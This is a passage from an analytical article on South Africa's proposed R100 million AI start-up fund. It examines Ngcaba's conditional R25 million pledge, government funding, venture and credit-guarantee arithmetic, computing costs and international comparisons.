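The first of those statements is a promise, but the second makes the money depend on state-backed lenders, none of which has publicly joined. Perhaps Ngcaba would pay anyway and was pressing them to join, but taken literally, he owes nothing until one of them agrees. He also switched from "I" to "we", so it is unclear whether the money would come from him or one of his firms. ITWeb's *Ngcaba puts R25m on the table for SA's R100m AI fund* (2026) quotes the condition but leaves it out of the headline.

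He can probably find the R25 million, which is about $1.5 million. His firm, Convergence Partners, closed a digital infrastructure fund in 2023 that is worth $296 million, roughly 200 times as much, with several development finance institutions among the investors. He said the contribution could grow "depending on consumption", meaning how much computing the start-ups used.

### From a computing fund to a venture fund

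Ngcaba wanted the fund to help start-ups rent chips, but by the end of the visit Ramaphosa was describing a broader plan. SAnews reported on 22 November that he said South Africa would set up a venture capital fund, starting with R100 million, and a credit guarantee fund, both for start-ups in AI and the wider technology industry. The government would try to match entrepreneurs' commitments and would invite private companies to take part. He gave no amount for the guarantee fund or the matching money.

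A computing fund pays a company's chip bills, while a company that sells shares to a venture capital fund can spend the money on whatever it needs. The same R100 million cannot fully pay for both, and Ngcaba has not said publicly whether his offer extends to the broader fund.

Cabinet's version, five days later, was more modest. Ntshavheni spoke of a venture capital fund "seeded by a South African entrepreneur". In the passage SAnews quotes, she did not mention the R100 million, the credit guarantee fund or the promise to seek matching money.

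| Item | Amount | Source of money | Status on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngcaba's share of the start-up fund | R25 million | Ngcaba or his firms | Offered, apparently on condition that development finance institutions join |
| Rest of the start-up fund | R75 million | None named | Ngcaba and the president have invited others to contribute |
| Government matching | Not stated | Not stated | An intention |
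| Credit guarantee fund | Not stated | None named | An intention |

*Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit* (Whitehead, 2026) accurately described the fund as a plan by entrepreneurs that the president supported. Other headlines were easier to misread, including *Ramaphosa announces R100m AI fund to back South African startups* (Patel, 2026) and allAfrica's "Ramaphosa's R100-Million Technology Plan", though allAfrica's summary credited entrepreneurs with the proposal. The president encouraged the confusion by telling reporters, "This is the fund that we are going to set up."

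### Who could supply the missing R75 million

If the government matched Ngcaba's offer rand for rand, the fund would have R50 million and need another R50 million. A development finance institution could easily afford that. In September the Development Bank of Southern Africa committed R240 million to a clean-technology fund, about 6 per cent of its R3.89 billion total, according to ITWeb's *DBSA backs R3.89bn Airnergize clean-tech fund* (2026). Two large commercial banks and other investors also contributed.

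But that fund is a safer investment. It targets businesses in solar power, storage, water, gas and transmission, which can often sign long contracts with their customers, while a young AI company may have no customers. The clean-technology fund also announced its first R2.4 billion in 2025 and did not finish raising money until September 2026. Ngcaba wants Ramaphosa to launch the start-up fund in the State of the Nation Address, probably about 12 weeks after the offer. Ramaphosa could announce it with part of the money in place, as long as he said how much.

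Development finance institutions can invest money they already hold once their boards approve, whereas a government department that wanted to match Ngcaba would need room in its budget.

### What the Treasury has set aside

Coverage of the February budget and October's mini-budget mentions no national allocation for AI. Departments may still pay for AI from their ordinary technology budgets, as SARS presumably does, but that is not new money for the action plan.

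In February the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, said data infrastructure was as critical as electricity, ports and transport, and promised to explore ways to help data centres expand. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported no sum for this. TechAfrica News' *South Africa’s 2026 Budget Allocates R700 Million to Communications and Digital Technology* (2026) linked a R700 million allocation for the communications department to the same ambitions. That is seven times the proposed fund, but the Treasury did not label it AI money.

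The closest thing to public funding for the plan is R150 million for the Presidency's digital services unit, which is building the MyMzansi services platform. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Citizen services project MyMzansi gets R150m boost*, found the allocation in the spending estimates published with the mini-budget on 21 October. The money is for the unit's technical capabilities, and the platform will first be used to issue and check digital school-leaving certificates. McLeod (2026), in *Treasury puts R150-million behind MyMzansi government app*, adds that the app should also carry the country's digital ID. Future AI services could use both the app and the ID, but this money would not help start-ups rent AI chips.

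Godongwana delivered the mini-budget a month before Ramaphosa announced the fund, so it could not be expected to include the fund. It does show how quickly money can follow a presidential priority. Ramaphosa announced measures against violence against women in September, and in October Godongwana (2026) told Parliament in *Medium-Term Budget Policy Statement 2026* that the Treasury had made additional money available for them. Schutters (2026) reported in *What South Africa’s mini-budget 2026 means for GBV, grants and fuel prices* that the government had redirected R6.2 billion to gender-based violence and child health, 62 times the amount of the proposed fund.

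The next opportunity is the Budget Review in February 2027. National Treasury's *2027 Medium Term Expenditure Framework (MTEF)* guidelines, which tell departments how to prepare their budgets for the three years from April 2027, call for continued restraint. In September, Godongwana criticised the government's technology record, complaining that workshops had replaced delivery and citing the missing AI strategy as an example, according to *Godongwana tears into his own government's ICT policy drift* (van Rooyen, 2026). He may want to see a finished plan before he funds it.

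The state could afford R100 million. It will spend R2.67 trillion in 2026/27, according to the South African Parliament, or about R100 million every 20 minutes. Provinces also spend larger sums. Gauteng, which includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, gave its e-government department R1.9 billion this year, according to Engineering News' *Gauteng e-Gov dept allocated R1.9bn to transform government and service delivery* (2026). That budget has to cover a new AI Office as well as networks, cybersecurity and many other things.

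### R100 million spread over 20 companies

Fund managers often charge about 2 per cent a year, which would come to R20 million if the venture fund raises the full R100 million and runs for ten years. The remaining R80 million would give 20 start-ups R4 million each. If a software engineer costs R1 million a year, each start-up could employ four engineers for one year, with nothing left for computing.

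Most of the companies will probably disappoint. Suppose 12 of the 20 fail completely, five return the R4 million and two return three times as much:

- 12 failures return nothing;
- five companies return R20 million between them;
- two companies return R24 million between them.

That makes R44 million. For investors just to get their R100 million back, the last company has to return R56 million, or 14 times what the fund invested in it. If the fund still owned a tenth of that company, it would have to sell for R560 million. Cabinet's "failing forward" approach suits a venture fund because a manager who avoided every likely failure would probably also avoid the one company that could make up for the other companies' losses.

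The missing R75 million therefore affects the fund's chance of success as well as its size. With only Ngcaba's R25 million and the same fees, the fund could back five companies. If each start-up has a one-in-20 chance of becoming a big success, a fund with 20 companies has a 64 per cent chance of backing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), while a fund with five has a 23 per cent chance. These figures assume that the companies succeed or fail independently. That is optimistic, because a single new model from a foreign laboratory could ruin several at once.

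### Half the loss on a loan

A credit guarantee fund promises to cover part of a bank's loss, rather than giving start-ups money, so that the bank will lend to companies it would otherwise refuse.

Suppose banks lend R1 million each to 100 technology companies, and the guarantee covers half of any loss. If 20 companies default and the banks recover R250,000 from each, the total loss is R15 million. The guarantee fund pays R7.5 million and the banks bear the rest. In this example, R7.5 million supports R100 million of lending because most borrowers repay. If 40 companies defaulted, the fund would owe R15 million, so it has to hold more than its expected loss.

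Covering only half the loss gives the bank a reason to choose borrowers carefully, but it also means the bank may still refuse to lend. In 2020 the government announced a R200 billion loan guarantee scheme for businesses hurt by the pandemic, with the state bearing most of the losses. Banks lent only about R18 billion under the scheme. Many firms didn't want more debt when they didn't know when their customers would return.

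AI start-ups could have a similar problem, because many go years without the regular income needed to repay a loan. The guarantee would better suit a firm that has, for example, won a contract with a hospital group and needs to pay for computing before the group pays its first invoice. The state already owns a company that guarantees small-business loans, Khula Credit Guarantee, so it might not need to create a new one.

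A state guarantee costs nothing when the government issues it, which makes it attractive when budgets are tight. But under the Public Finance Management Act, a minister needs the finance minister's written agreement to issue a guarantee that binds the National Revenue Fund. The Treasury would therefore have to agree to any such guarantee for start-ups, even if no spending is planned for the first year.

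### How much computing it would rent

Ngcaba's original idea is the easiest to price. In 2025 the American cloud company Lambda listed Nvidia's B200, an advanced AI chip, at roughly $5 an hour. At that price, R100 million (about $6 million) would rent one chip for 1.2 million hours, or 137 chips for a year. Ngcaba's quarter of the money would pay for 300,000 hours.

If 20 start-ups shared the full amount equally, each would get 60,000 hours, enough to run a server with eight of these chips for about ten months. That is a useful amount for a small company. If adapting an open model takes eight chips for three days, a start-up could do it about 100 times, or use most of the hours to answer customers' questions.

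On a national scale, 1.2 million hours of chip time is very little. The 38,000 chips that India has arranged for its researchers and companies would provide that much in less than a day and a half.

Rental prices change quickly, but long contracts are usually cheaper than hourly rental, so the fund should probably commit its money in stages. It should also let start-ups rent from any supplier, because Convergence Partners invests in digital infrastructure, and the fund would lose public trust if it sent customers to companies in which its founder had a stake.

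### Small beside other money

South African start-ups raised $394 million in 2024, according to the newsletter *Africa: The Big Deal*, which counts loans and grants as well as sales of shares. The proposed R100 million fund equals about 1.5 per cent of that, and would add about 0.4 per cent a year if it invested the money over four years. Tyme Group, which owns TymeBank, raised $250 million in December 2024, about 40 times the size of the fund.

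Other governments have planned much larger programmes. Brazil, also a middle-income country, announced an AI plan in 2024 worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion, or around $19 a person) over several years, though that includes loans and money from existing funds. India, which is poorer than South Africa, approved about $1.25 billion over five years, or 86 cents a person. The South African fund would come to about 10 cents a person, and so far Ngcaba has offered only a quarter of that. Britain, which is far richer, included more than £700 million for AI safety and technology firms in its October budget, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*.

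These programmes pay for much more than start-ups. India's and Brazil's both include computing for researchers as well as training, for example, so a fair comparison would add whatever else South Africa's action plan funds. No one has announced any such funding yet.

### Whether it could draw in private money

A small fund could still matter if it attracted other investors. Many investors avoid very young companies because checking one costs nearly as much as checking a large one, even though they would invest far less in it. A fund that did the checking and supplied half the money would make it easier for them to invest. If it put R4 million into each of 20 companies and required private investors to match that, the companies would get R160 million instead of R80 million. A separate scheme already offers South African start-ups €100,000, just under R2 million, to help them attract private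 investment, according to Bizcommunity's *develoPPP Ventures launches new call in South Africa*.

The best-known success is Israel's Yozma programme, which the government started in 1993 with $100 million. Most of the money went into ten venture funds, each with private partners. The partners could later buy out the state's share cheaply, so they kept most of the gains if a fund did well. The funds attracted more private than public money, and Israel's venture industry grew rapidly. But Yozma had about 16 times as many dollars as the South African proposal, and many engineers had just moved to Israel from the former Soviet Union.

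James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann compared companies in 25 countries and reported in the *Review of Finance* in 2015 that those with both government-sponsored and private venture investors raised more money than those with private investors alone. This may partly be because stronger companies attract both kinds of investor.

Public support can also push private investors out. Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh found in 2006 that tax-favoured funds in Canada had displaced other venture investors, possibly by so much that the total supply of capital fell. South Africa's Treasury let a tax break for venture capital expire in 2021 after finding that most of the money had gone into low-risk or guaranteed-return ventures. R100 million is too little to displace many investors, but its managers could likewise choose companies that would have found money anyway.

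The more serious objection is that South African AI companies may need later funding and customers more than they need early money. A start-up that does well with R4 million may need R50 million two years later, and the fund would have nothing left to give it. The start-up might then find an American investor and move its headquarters. It also needs customers, as Pelonomi Moiloa of Lelapa AI pointed out. One large government contract could be worth more to a start-up than the fund's entire investment, and would show other investors that there is demand for the product.

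R100 million looks large enough for a worthwhile trial but too small to change the industry. The trial would be more informative if the fund invested only alongside private money and published how much each company raised from others. The fund should also report which of the companies it turned down found investors anyway, because that would help to show whether its money made a difference.
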